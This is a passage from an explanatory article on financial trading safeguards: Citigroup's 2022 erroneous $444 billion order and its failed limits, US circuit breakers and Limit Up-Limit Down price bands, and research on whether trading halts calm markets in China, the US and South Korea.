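On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket of 349 European shares came to $444 billion. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value at the previous day's closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

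The FCA traced what happened to the basket after that.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
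| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits stopped more than half the basket's value, but they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each, more than 11 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell.

Before the orders left the system, the trader had to confirm them in a final window. It showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. So missing data does not fully explain why the soft limits failed.

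Citigroup had good reason to doubt its warnings before 2022. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). After a smaller mishap on the same desk that November, a trader said that one of the pop-up warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

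Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire London basket. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the accident and cut the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million.

The lower limit per share would not have been enough by itself, because 291 orders of up to $250 million each could still have let through as much as $73 billion. Even the $4 billion cap is loose for an order like this one, since it would allow a basket 50 times too large, worth $2.9 billion. But a cap of, say, $500 million might have blocked real business, because the client's trade behind the order was worth about $1.1 billion.

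Citigroup's $48 million loss was small beside $444 billion, largely because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. It sold about $100 million of shares a minute for just under 14 minutes. The system also suspended most of the orders, mainly because they were generating messages too quickly. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The trader found the mistake by looking at the desk's positions, which showed net sales of $800 million and rising instead of a large purchase.

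### Limits that staff changed, disabled or worked around

The PRA's notice describes earlier problems at Citigroup that came from who controlled a limit, not from its value. A system that quoted prices to clients had a maximum order value that could block a quote. The traders this limit was supposed to restrain changed it about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, and 31 of those changes raised it. Each change needed approval from a risk committee, but the traders did not know this and never asked for it.

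In January 2021, Citigroup's trading staff asked its technology team to switch off some checks in an order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders, along with its volume and price checks. Nobody noticed until May, when an exchange spotted Citigroup sending about 600 orders a second for one share. Citigroup had generated more than a million orders by the time its staff stopped the program 18 minutes later. Its monitoring raised no alarm because the alarm depended on the missing check.

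A hard limit can also cause a loss by blocking only one side of a transaction, which can be riskier than blocking both. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell about 3.5 million of the same shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, but did not notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had rejected the sale too. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

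The two British regulators together fined Citigroup £61.6 million for its failings, considerably more than it had lost on the trade. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### British rules and recent American findings

The British rules on algorithmic trading also let each firm set its own limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires a firm to have risk controls "suitable to the business it operates", with appropriate thresholds and limits.

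The British rules go further than Rule 15c3-5 on testing and monitoring. Firms must fully test their trading systems, and the PRA criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. A full test might have shown that an order for hundreds of billions of dollars could get from the trader's screen to the exchange. Citigroup had also set up a team in 2018 to meet a requirement for independent real-time monitoring. On the day of the accident, the team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team e-mailed a colleague about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

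The SEC still maintained the rule in 2025, when its staff sought to renew approval for the records brokers must keep under it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its guidance for 2026, lists faults similar to Merrill's a decade earlier. Some firms set thresholds too high for their business, and some could not produce documents to justify their thresholds. Others let an exchange set their limits, or ran several control systems without adding up the totals.

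FINRA also found firms that exempted certain types of order from their price checks, such as orders for the closing auction. Knight's price cap had similarly left out orders for the opening auction.

FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order that hit a soft limit, and that a supervisor separately review the reasons. Citigroup's traders could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, and having to write a reason for each release would at least have slowed them down. FINRA also recommends testing whether hard limits trigger, using cases such as a large order in a thinly traded share.

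## How US stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too fast

A broker's limits cover only that broker's orders, but US exchanges also have limits that respond to price moves, regardless of whose orders caused them. A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when a broad index falls far enough. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) sets a moving price band for each stock and pauses trading in that stock if its price stays at the edge of the band.

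### The market-wide breaker

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, with its previous close. The thresholds below come from the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The second column uses an example previous close of 6,000. All times are New York time.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Halt between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | Halt after 3:25 p.m. |
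|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 20% | 4,800 | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers after the halt and then falls 7% again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%. Even a steep rise doesn't trigger the breaker.

The 15-minute halt is a minimum because each stock must reopen through an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. On the NYSE, a market maker can run the auction by hand, which may take longer. The NYSE holds no reopening auctions after 3:50 p.m., which is presumably why the two shorter halts cannot be triggered late in the day.

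Exchanges adopted the first breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day. The breakers were meant to give buyers and sellers time to notice a large move and respond. According to the Federal Register, they were a "speed bump" and were not meant to keep prices from reaching a new level.

Under the older rule, trading halted when the Dow fell by 10%, 20% or 30%, thresholds that the NYSE converted into points once a quarter. In 1998 the first threshold was 800 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker*. A fall of that size halted trading for an hour if it happened before 2 p.m. and for half an hour if it happened between 2 and 2:30, but had no effect after 2:30. Because the number of points was fixed for the quarter, the percentage it represented changed as the Dow moved. If the Dow rose from 8,000 to 9,000,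 an 800-point fall went from 10% to less than 9%.

This rule was still in force during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes at about 2:45 p.m. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, just short of the first threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading so late in the afternoon. The SEC approved the present thresholds in 2012, and trading was halted under them on 9 March 2020 (JD Supra, 2020).

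### From single-stock halts to price bands

A single stock can collapse without moving an index much, so soon after the flash crash the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks. These breakers, which later halted six stocks during Knight's malfunction, paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% within five minutes. The pause began only after the trade that triggered it had gone through, and a single mistaken trade could trigger one.

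Nasdaq's *LULD FAQ* explains that the exchanges designed LULD to replace these breakers. LULD adds a sanity check before the trade by requiring exchanges and other trading venues to have procedures that prevent trades outside a stock's price band. A mistaken order at an absurd price should therefore fail without pausing trading. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) began on 8 April 2013, but in its first phase it could not trigger a pause after 3:30 p.m. It therefore did not protect Anadarko's $90 shares that May, when Merrill Lynch's orders crashed them just before the close. LULD now runs until the close, and at that hour the band for a stock like Anadarko would be 10% wide on each side, which would prevent trades below about $81.

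### How the band moves

Two central data processors collect trades and quotes from all the exchanges and calculate the bands. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reproduces the full LULD plan, including this procedure.

The band is centred on a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The processor keeps recalculating this average but changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%. Each new reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. At the start of the day, the processor uses the opening price.

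The width of the band depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies, and the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade like stocks. Almost everything else is in Tier 2.

| Previous close | Tier 1: distance from reference price | Tier 2: distance from reference price |
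|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

If a fund uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily moves, the plan multiplies the width of the fund's price bands by the same factor. From 3:35 p.m. to the close, the plan also doubles the width for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. The bands do not apply to the opening, reopening or closing auctions.

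### One stock, from band to pause

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00 and a price band of $23.75 to $26.25.

| Time | Event | Reference price | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Trading is normal | $25.00 | $23.75 to $26.25 |
| 11:02:00 | The five-minute average has fallen by 1.6% | $24.60 | $23.37 to $25.83 |
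| 11:02:40 | The lowest offer reaches $23.37 and finds no buyer | $24.60 | $23.37 to $25.83 |
| 11:02:55 | Shares are still on offer at $23.37, so a pause begins | None | No trading |
| 11:07:55 | An auction reopens the stock at $22.80 | $22.80 | $21.66 to $23.94 |

At 11:02:40 the stock enters a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Trading can continue inside the band, but the processor stops updating the band. Someone can post a bid of $23.30, but nobody can trade with it because it is below the band.

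The stock leaves the limit state if, within 15 seconds, buyers take every share on offer at $23.37 or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a pause for all venues. If sellers are offering 5,000 shares and buyers take 4,900, the remaining 100 are enough to cause the pause. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the pause, and after five minutes the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction.

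The new price of $22.80 is 2.4% below the band in force before the pause and 8.8% below the 11 a.m. price. So a band delays a large fall but does not prevent it.

A limit state usually ends without a pause. In 2025, the committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. The same process applies when a price rises, except that the limit state begins when the highest bid reaches the top of the band.

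Because the band follows recent trades, a steady fall may not trigger a pause. If a stock loses 1% a minute and trades evenly, its price stays about 2.5% below the five-minute average. The delay in updating the reference price adds at most another 1%, so the price remains inside a 5% band. After half an hour the stock would be down 26% without a pause. The bicycle workshop's moving median had the same weakness. The weakness is more defensible here, because a share price can have a good reason to fall 26% and nobody would want an exchange to forbid it.

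### 24 August 2015: funds without prices for their parts

Share prices were already falling sharply before US exchanges opened on Monday 24 August 2015. LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs, accounted for 1,058 of those pauses. The pauses affected 327 of these products, an average of more than three each, even though LULD's price bands were then twice their usual width for the first 15 minutes of trading.

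An ETF normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms profit from any gap. If the ETF trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares. To do this safely, they need to know what those shares are worth.

Many of the prices were missing that morning. The NYSE opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The figures are from the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In other stocks, 220 LULD pauses removed prices for five minutes or longer.

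Suppose a fund holds one share each of four companies, all of which closed at $25 on Friday. On Monday two open at $23 and the other two have not opened. The fund's holdings are worth $96 if the missing two have not moved, $92 if they have fallen as far as the others, and less if they have fallen further. A cautious firm will bid below $92, and an investor who sells at that price pushes the fund towards the edge of its own price band. If this leads to a pause, the fund has no current price either. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some of these products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, Markets Media reported.

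Missing prices can't be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 also swung widely, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. The SEC staff found that exchange-traded products had over 90% fewer shares than normal on offer or bid for near the current price, while trading volume was several times higher than normal. With so few orders waiting, a large sale would have moved prices a long way even if every stock had opened. Trading was not paused in 80% of the products.

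The missing prices also affected the market-wide breaker. The publisher of the S&P 500 calculated the index from trades on each stock's listing exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for any NYSE stock that had not opened there. Those stocks were already trading at lower prices on other venues, so the index fell only 5.2% at its worst, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. Using live prices from all venues, SEC staff calculated that the fund's holdings had fallen 8%. An index based on those prices would have passed the 7% threshold and triggered a 15-minute market-wide halt.

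### 3 June 2024: bands in the wrong place

On 3 June 2024, the processor that calculates the price bands for NYSE-listed stocks published incorrect bands from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. The Consolidated Tape Association, which is responsible for the processor, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that a new software release might have caused the errors. The association fixed the problem by switching to a second data center that still ran the previous version.

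An NYSE spokesperson told FTF News (2024) that the faulty bands had triggered pauses in up to 40 stocks. The Lewiston Tribune (2024) reported that the CTA's list of possibly affected stocks included Chipotle, Bank of Montreal and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares.

At about 9:50 a.m., Berkshire's Class A shares fell 99.97% within seconds, from about $622,000 to about $185, according to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). News of the price spread on social media, and some of the broker's customers rushed to buy. Meanwhile, Berkshire's Class B shares were down just 1.1%, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024). An owner can convert one Class A share into 1,500 Class B shares, so comparing the two prices would have shown that $185 was an error.

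A price band in the wrong place can both pause stocks that are trading normally and fail to block trades at absurd prices. A correctly placed band of even 10% would have blocked any trade in Berkshire's Class A shares below about $560,000.

The faulty bands explain why nothing blocked the $185 trades, but not why anyone could sell at that price. A sell order should trade with the highest bids first, and minutes earlier people had been paying more than $600,000. For this reason, Joe Saluzzi, a trader quoted by Markets Media (2024), objected that the official explanation did not "add up".

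The NYSE decided to cancel the bad Berkshire trades, according to the Bangkok Post's *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts* (2024). The halts were harder to put right, because the exchange had to work out which ones the faulty bands had caused, and investors had already lost the chance to trade. The finance professor James Angel asked how anyone could cancel a halt afterwards.

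Under the LULD plan, an exchange may calculate a price band itself if the processor has not published one but a reference price is available. This does not help when the processor publishes a wrong band, because an exchange that trusts the band has no reason to calculate another. Each exchange could protect itself by comparing every new band with the stock's recent trade prices and rejecting any band that is far from them.

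### Overnight trading from December 2026

US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered it, but overnight trades made up only 0.8% of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few orders waiting, one mistaken order can move a price a long way.

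The daytime bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved a simpler system for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. That system uses two reference prices, the day's official close and the last regular-sized trade before 7:45 p.m., so that the band reflects news released after the close. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one and stays fixed all night.

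Each edge of a stock's price band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. This prevents cheap stocks from having bands only a few cents wide, but it widens their bands considerably.

| Closing price | Price at 7:45 p.m. | Overnight band | Daytime Tier 2 band around the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | $24.00 | $19.20 to $30.00 | $22.50 to $27.50 |
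| $10.00 | $10.00 | $7.00 to $13.00 | $9.00 to $11.00 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | Up to $5.00, with no lower limit | $1.60 to $2.40 |

For a $2 stock, subtracting $3 gives a negative price, so the band offers no protection against a fall. The stock could also rise 150% before reaching the top of the band.

Overnight, exchanges reject orders outside the band and continue trading inside it, with no limit state or automatic pause. They left out the pause because they doubted that enough people would be trading at night for a reopening auction to produce a good price. If a company announces terrible news at 10 p.m., its stock may therefore stay at the bottom of the band with many sellers and no buyers. The listing exchange can then halt the stock, but the halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session.

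The exchanges expect the new overnight bands to affect only about one security a night. They based this estimate on trades at Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue that already rejected orders more than 20% from a reference price. They couldn't see the rejected orders, so they counted stocks that traded at least 18% from the reference price. Blue Ocean is a small market, and the exchanges plan to collect data and propose replacing the bands in 2027, probably with ones that move during the night.

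The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results early in the morning, and the exchanges wanted prices to move freely in response. Neither set of bands applies from then until 9:30 a.m.

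## Whether trading halts calm markets: China in 2016, the United States in 2020, South Korea in 2026

Halting a whole market does more harm than rejecting one absurd price, because it also stops everyone with a good reason to trade. Economists disagree about whether a halt calms a falling market or speeds up the fall. Much of the disagreement concerns the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

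### The cases for and against a halt

A trading halt gives people time to think. When prices drop within minutes, a trader often can't tell whether there is bad news or only a rush of orders, and selling first can seem safest. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites a 1991 argument by Greenwald and Stein that a halt can help by making more information available to traders who lack it.

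A halt also gives buyers time to arrive. A pension fund willing to buy after an 8% fall may need ten minutes to get approval, while a program can sell in milliseconds. Firms can also use the pause to find and withdraw mistaken orders like those that Knight and Citigroup sent.

One argument against a halt is that people who have to trade that day may rush to do so before it begins. Suppose a fund must sell $100 million of shares by the close to repay departing investors, and plans to sell $20 million an hour. If the index is down 6% and a halt is due at 7%, the fund risks being unable to finish, so it sells everything at once. If enough others do the same, the index falls 7% when it might have stopped at 6%.

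The first US halt, on 27 October 1997, did not calm the market that afternoon. By 2:36 p.m. the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%, and the circuit breaker then in force stopped trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow took 24 minutes to reach the next threshold, a total fall of 550 points, which closed the market early. Prices steadied the next day.

### Two models of the magnet effect

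Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, turned the early-selling argument into a formal model. The traders in it trade to meet needs that arise outside the market, like the fund that must repay its investors. Because they expect a halt, they trade earlier, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. Their orders therefore move prices further than they would have later, which can trigger the halt.

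Subrahmanyam also considers a large market and a smaller "satellite" market that halt together. Traders move from the large market to the small one, so price swings shrink in the large market and grow in the small one. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, also shifts to the small market. A researcher who studied only the large market would see calmer prices and credit the breaker, although some of the swings had just moved to the small market.

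Chen and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast company dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares whenever prices fall. Once it closes they can't, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. The optimists therefore have to clear their debts before the market closes, and the pessimists have to be willing to hold the shares the optimists sell.

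Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $90, and the optimists own 90% of the wealth. In ordinary trading, the price is roughly an average weighted by wealth, or about $99. When the halt begins, the price falls to $90, however little the pessimists own. If each group owned half the wealth, the ordinary price would be about $95, and the halt would lower it by about $5 instead of $9. The researchers were surprised to find that the halt distorts prices most when pessimists hold little of the wealth.

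The optimists start selling before the halt. Near the threshold, each piece of bad news lowers the value of the shares and also makes a halt more likely, which leads to more selling. Price swings grow, and the index becomes more likely to reach the threshold in the next few minutes than it would be with no breaker. This difference is negligible when the index is far from the threshold, grows as the index gets closer, and vanishes when the index is so close that it would reach the threshold either way.

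A regulator who counts how often the market fell as far as a proposed threshold before it had a breaker will underestimate how often the breaker will trip.

In the model, a tighter threshold shrinks the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest prices, because the market closes before prices can go further. But it can also make prices jump around more while the market is open. A breaker can therefore look successful by one common measure of volatility and harmful by another, which could lead people to disagree about the same market.

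The 2017 draft found that a halt makes investors worse off because it prevents them from sharing risk. In the published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), a halt can leave investors better or worse off. It hurts those who sell to escape a risk they can't bear, but may save those who trade on a mistaken belief from a bad bet. A halt can raise overall welfare if irrational speculation is the more important motive for trading, and lower it if risk sharing is. A 7% fall in the index isn't enough to tell which motive is driving the sales.

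In the draft's model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt exposes investors to much less risk, so it should have a weaker effect on prices beforehand.

### China: two closures in four days

China's circuit breaker did close the market for the day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced it in January 2016, after a steep fall in share prices in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended the session.

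On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. After the first halt, it fell the remaining two percentage points in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including a 15-minute halt. The commission suspended the rule that day.

China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. The US thresholds are less likely to cause a rush to sell, because the second is six points beyond the first and also brings only a short halt.

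Chen blames the tightness of the 5% threshold. Interviewed by Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen argued that a threshold should suit the market's ordinary volatility, which is higher in China than in the United States. As a rough illustration, if a market's daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% fall is five standard deviations and should almost never happen. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, the same fall is only two standard deviations, and under a normal distribution it would happen on about 2.3% of days, or nearly six times a year. Extreme days are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution, so the true figure would probably be higher.

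The magnet effect predicts a fall like the seven-minute one on 4 January, but investors could also have been reacting to bad news they had taken in during the 15-minute halt. Nobody can observe how far the index would have fallen without the rule, and two days are too few to decide between these explanations. Even so, the commission could see that the thresholds were too tight for the market.

### The United States: four halts in ten days

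Before the pandemic, the US circuit breaker had tripped only once since 1988. In March 2020 it halted trading four times in ten days, each time after a 7% fall.

The World Federation of Exchanges studied these halts and announced the results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers compared detailed trade and quote records from before and after each halt for companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. On average, returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against the magnet effect.

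The Federation represents exchanges, which operate the breakers, and its chief executive said the findings showed that the US breakers were adequately designed. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the method closely. A breaker trips at one of the worst moments of a bad day, so conditions would often improve afterwards even if the halt did nothing. Comparing companies inside and outside the S&P 500 doesn't solve this problem, because the halts stopped trading in both groups. The comparison tests only whether index membership mattered, and the researchers found no significant difference.

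One of the Federation's results is less favourable to market-wide halts. Traders who supply liquidity, such as market makers, were more reluctant to do so after these halts than after halts in single stocks. The halts may have caused this reluctance, or these traders may just face more risk on a day when the whole market collapses.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, a method meant to remove changes that would have happened anyway. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the halted group. For example, if price swings grow by three points in the halted group and by two in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the halt is one point.

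By this method, the four halts increased price swings right after trading resumed. They also widened the spread between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive. But trading volume rose, and so did purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first. The extra purchases are the most direct evidence from March 2020 that a pause helps to bring in buyers. However, the halts covered every US stock, so they can only be compared with other times or other markets, and the estimate is reliable only if those are similar enough.

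Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it nears a circuit-breaker threshold. They used trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, which closely track the S&P 500, and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, trading volume rose and price moves skewed more towards sharp falls. This method has the advantage of not depending on the few days when the breaker tripped.

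However, price swings tend to grow in a steep fall whether or not a market has a breaker. Researchers could use the US rule to separate the effect of the fall itself from fear of a halt, because the 7% threshold stops applying at 3:25 p.m. If the index is down 6%, fear of a halt should affect prices at 3:10 but not at 3:40. Comparing the two times would have to allow for the usual surge in trading before the close.

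The two findings on the magnet effect may both be right. Investors in a hurry to sell would probably turn to index futures, which are among the most heavily traded products in the world, before selling shares in the smallest S&P 500 companies. Traders could therefore have rushed to sell the futures that Chen and colleagues studied but held back from selling the shares that the Federation studied.

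Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as watching prices. But all four halts came from one crisis, so we would learn little about a crash caused by a faulty program even from a perfect study of them.

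### South Korea's sidecars

South Korea has had far more halts. Before a full halt, the Korea Exchange can use a sidecar, a partial circuit breaker that pauses program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares at once.

*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) explains the sidecar rule for shares on the KOSPI, the main market. A sidecar begins when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have been up or down at least 5% for one minute. The exchange then suspends program sell orders for five minutes if futures have fallen, or program buy orders if they have risen. Other orders and futures trading continue. The exchange can use a sidecar only once a day, and not in the first five or last 40 minutes of trading, according to Digital Today (2026).

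The sidecar is meant to stop a sudden move in futures from spreading to shares. If futures fall below the value of the shares they track, a program can profit by buying the futures and selling the shares, which pushes share prices down too. The sidecar pauses those sales for five minutes.

If the KOSPI index stays down at least 8% for a minute, a full circuit breaker halts all trading in its shares for 20 minutes. Hwang (2026) reported one such halt on the afternoon of 23 June.

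The exchange introduced sidecars in 1996 and has used the present threshold since May 2001. They were rare in the years that followed, with none from 2012 to 2019. The record for one year was 26, in 2008, during the global financial crisis. In 2026, the KOSPI had 49 by 23 September, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026). By 25 November it had 62, or more than one for every four trading days. Edaily (2026), a Korean business newspaper, compared that total with 60 in the previous 24 years combined.

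Full halts also became common. On 6 November the exchange halted trading for the tenth time that year, after worries about AI spending set off a fall in US technology shares, as The Korea Times reported in *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened, so the sidecar rule was not yet in effect for the day.

### Whether the sidecars worked

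Critics told Lee that sidecars had failed to contain the falls. On 28 and 29 July, share prices kept falling after a sidecar until the full breaker halted trading. The same happened on 15 October on the KOSDAQ, a secondary market for smaller companies.

These are the most dramatic cases, so they may not be typical. Another Digital Today report (2026) lists the year's first ten KOSPI sidecars, including those on quieter days.

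| Date in 2026 | Program orders paused | Full breaker that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Sell | No |
| 3 February | Buy | No |
| 6 February | Sell | No |
| 3 March | Sell | No |
| 4 March | Sell | Yes |
| 5 March | Buy | No |
| 9 March | Sell | Yes |
| 10 March | Buy | No |
| 18 March | Buy | No |
| 23 March | Sell | No |

The market triggered the full circuit breaker on two of the six days when the exchange paused sell orders. The other four days don't prove that the sidecar worked, because most 5% falls would stop short of 8% anyway. Many of these moves were rebounds, since three of the four pauses in buying came the day after a pause in selling.

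Lee also reports the critics' version of the magnet effect. As futures near the threshold, investors may rush to place orders before program trading stops, and unfilled orders may then pile up during the five minutes and flood the market afterwards. Both are plausible, but the magnet effect can't easily explain how common sidecars became. The KOSPI had 20 by 3 June, 11 of which paused buying, according to Kim (2026), in *‘Roller-coaster-like moves’ KOSPI sidecar already 20 times this year*. In the 2017 model, a halt that follows a rise makes prices less likely to reach the threshold. The model also assumes that the whole market closes, but investors can still sell manually during a sidecar.

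The economist Shin Se-don defended the mechanism, telling Lee that the market had become badly overheated and that some correction was inevitable. The KOSPI had risen by 109% between the start of the year and 3 June. Shin's argument explains why a sidecar could not prevent the fall, but it isn't evidence that the five-minute pause did any good.

The exchange's defence is easier to test. According to Park (2026), it resisted calls to abolish the sidecar and described it as a safety valve against shocks passing between futures and shares. To test that claim, a researcher would need to check whether share prices moved more smoothly during and after the pause than they would have if programs had kept selling. Whether the index kept falling matters little by that standard.

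South Korea had more than 60 sidecars in a year, so such a check is far more feasible there than in the United States. One could compare days when futures stayed 5% down for a full minute, triggering a sidecar, with days when they recovered after 50 seconds. Market conditions on the two kinds of day should be similar, so a consistent difference afterwards would probably come from the pause. This would not measure the magnet effect, because traders expected a sidecar on both kinds of day. To measure that, one could compare 4.5% falls when a sidecar was possible with similar falls after the exchange had used its one sidecar for the day.

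### When a threshold trips too often

A sidecar automatically blocks program orders and warns everyone else. Frequent use weakens the warning. By 7 September, sidecars had been triggered 77 times across the two Korean markets, and the business professor Seo Ji-yong (2026) wrote that investors risked treating an alarm that rang every other day as everyday noise. One investor had already told Digital Today in March of feeling indifferent to them. Frequent use doesn't weaken the block on program orders, but it does add to the harm, because each block also delays trades that would have corrected prices.

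Ordinary price moves became larger in 2026. Kim attributes this partly to the market's rapid rise and its concentration in chipmakers, led by Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Critics say the 2001 threshold no longer suits the market, partly because algorithmic and high-frequency trading have grown so much. Its age alone can't be the problem, since it went eight years without triggering a sidecar.

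A threshold that adjusts to recent volatility would trip less often, but it would also loosen as the market became more dangerous. If the exchange paused program trading at four times the average daily move of the past three months, the sidecar would begin at 4% when the average move was 1%. If the average rose to 2.5%, the sidecar would not begin until 10%, after the full breaker had already halted trading at 8%.

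Another option is to measure the speed of a move instead of its size since the previous day. Hong Kong compares the price at which a large company's shares are about to trade with the price five minutes earlier. If the difference is too great, trading continues for five minutes within a price band. This suits sudden errors better than the Korean rule, which can trip because of overnight news. On 25 November, for example, the KOSPI sidecar began at 9:08 a.m., soon after the exchange was first allowed to use it that day. But Hong Kong's method, like the US price bands, can miss a steady fall.

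The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how the market arrives at a price. South Korea's exchange said in July that it would improve the system if necessary. On 23 November the KOSPI threshold was still 5% for one minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

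South Korea's financial regulator tightened the rules on funds that promise a multiple of a single share's daily return, which can enlarge price swings. A fund with $100 that promises double the return needs $200 of exposure to the share. If the share falls 5%, the fund loses $10 and has $90 left, with $190 of exposure. It then has to sell $10 of exposure while the price is falling to get back to double, or $180. Since 19 August, investors have had to complete a mock trading session before buying these funds, under rules in the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). The KOSPI had only six sidecars between 30 July and 23 September, but another 13 in the following nine weeks.

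## Lowest and highest permitted prices: online sellers and Australia's power market

Most businesses can't halt a market when a price looks wrong, but they can reject any price outside a range they chose in advance. A floor is the lowest price a program may set or accept, and a ceiling is the highest. These sanity checks on individual prices are easy to write, but a faulty program can skip checks in its own code, and a sensible limit can be badly wrong a year later.

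### The $23.7 million book

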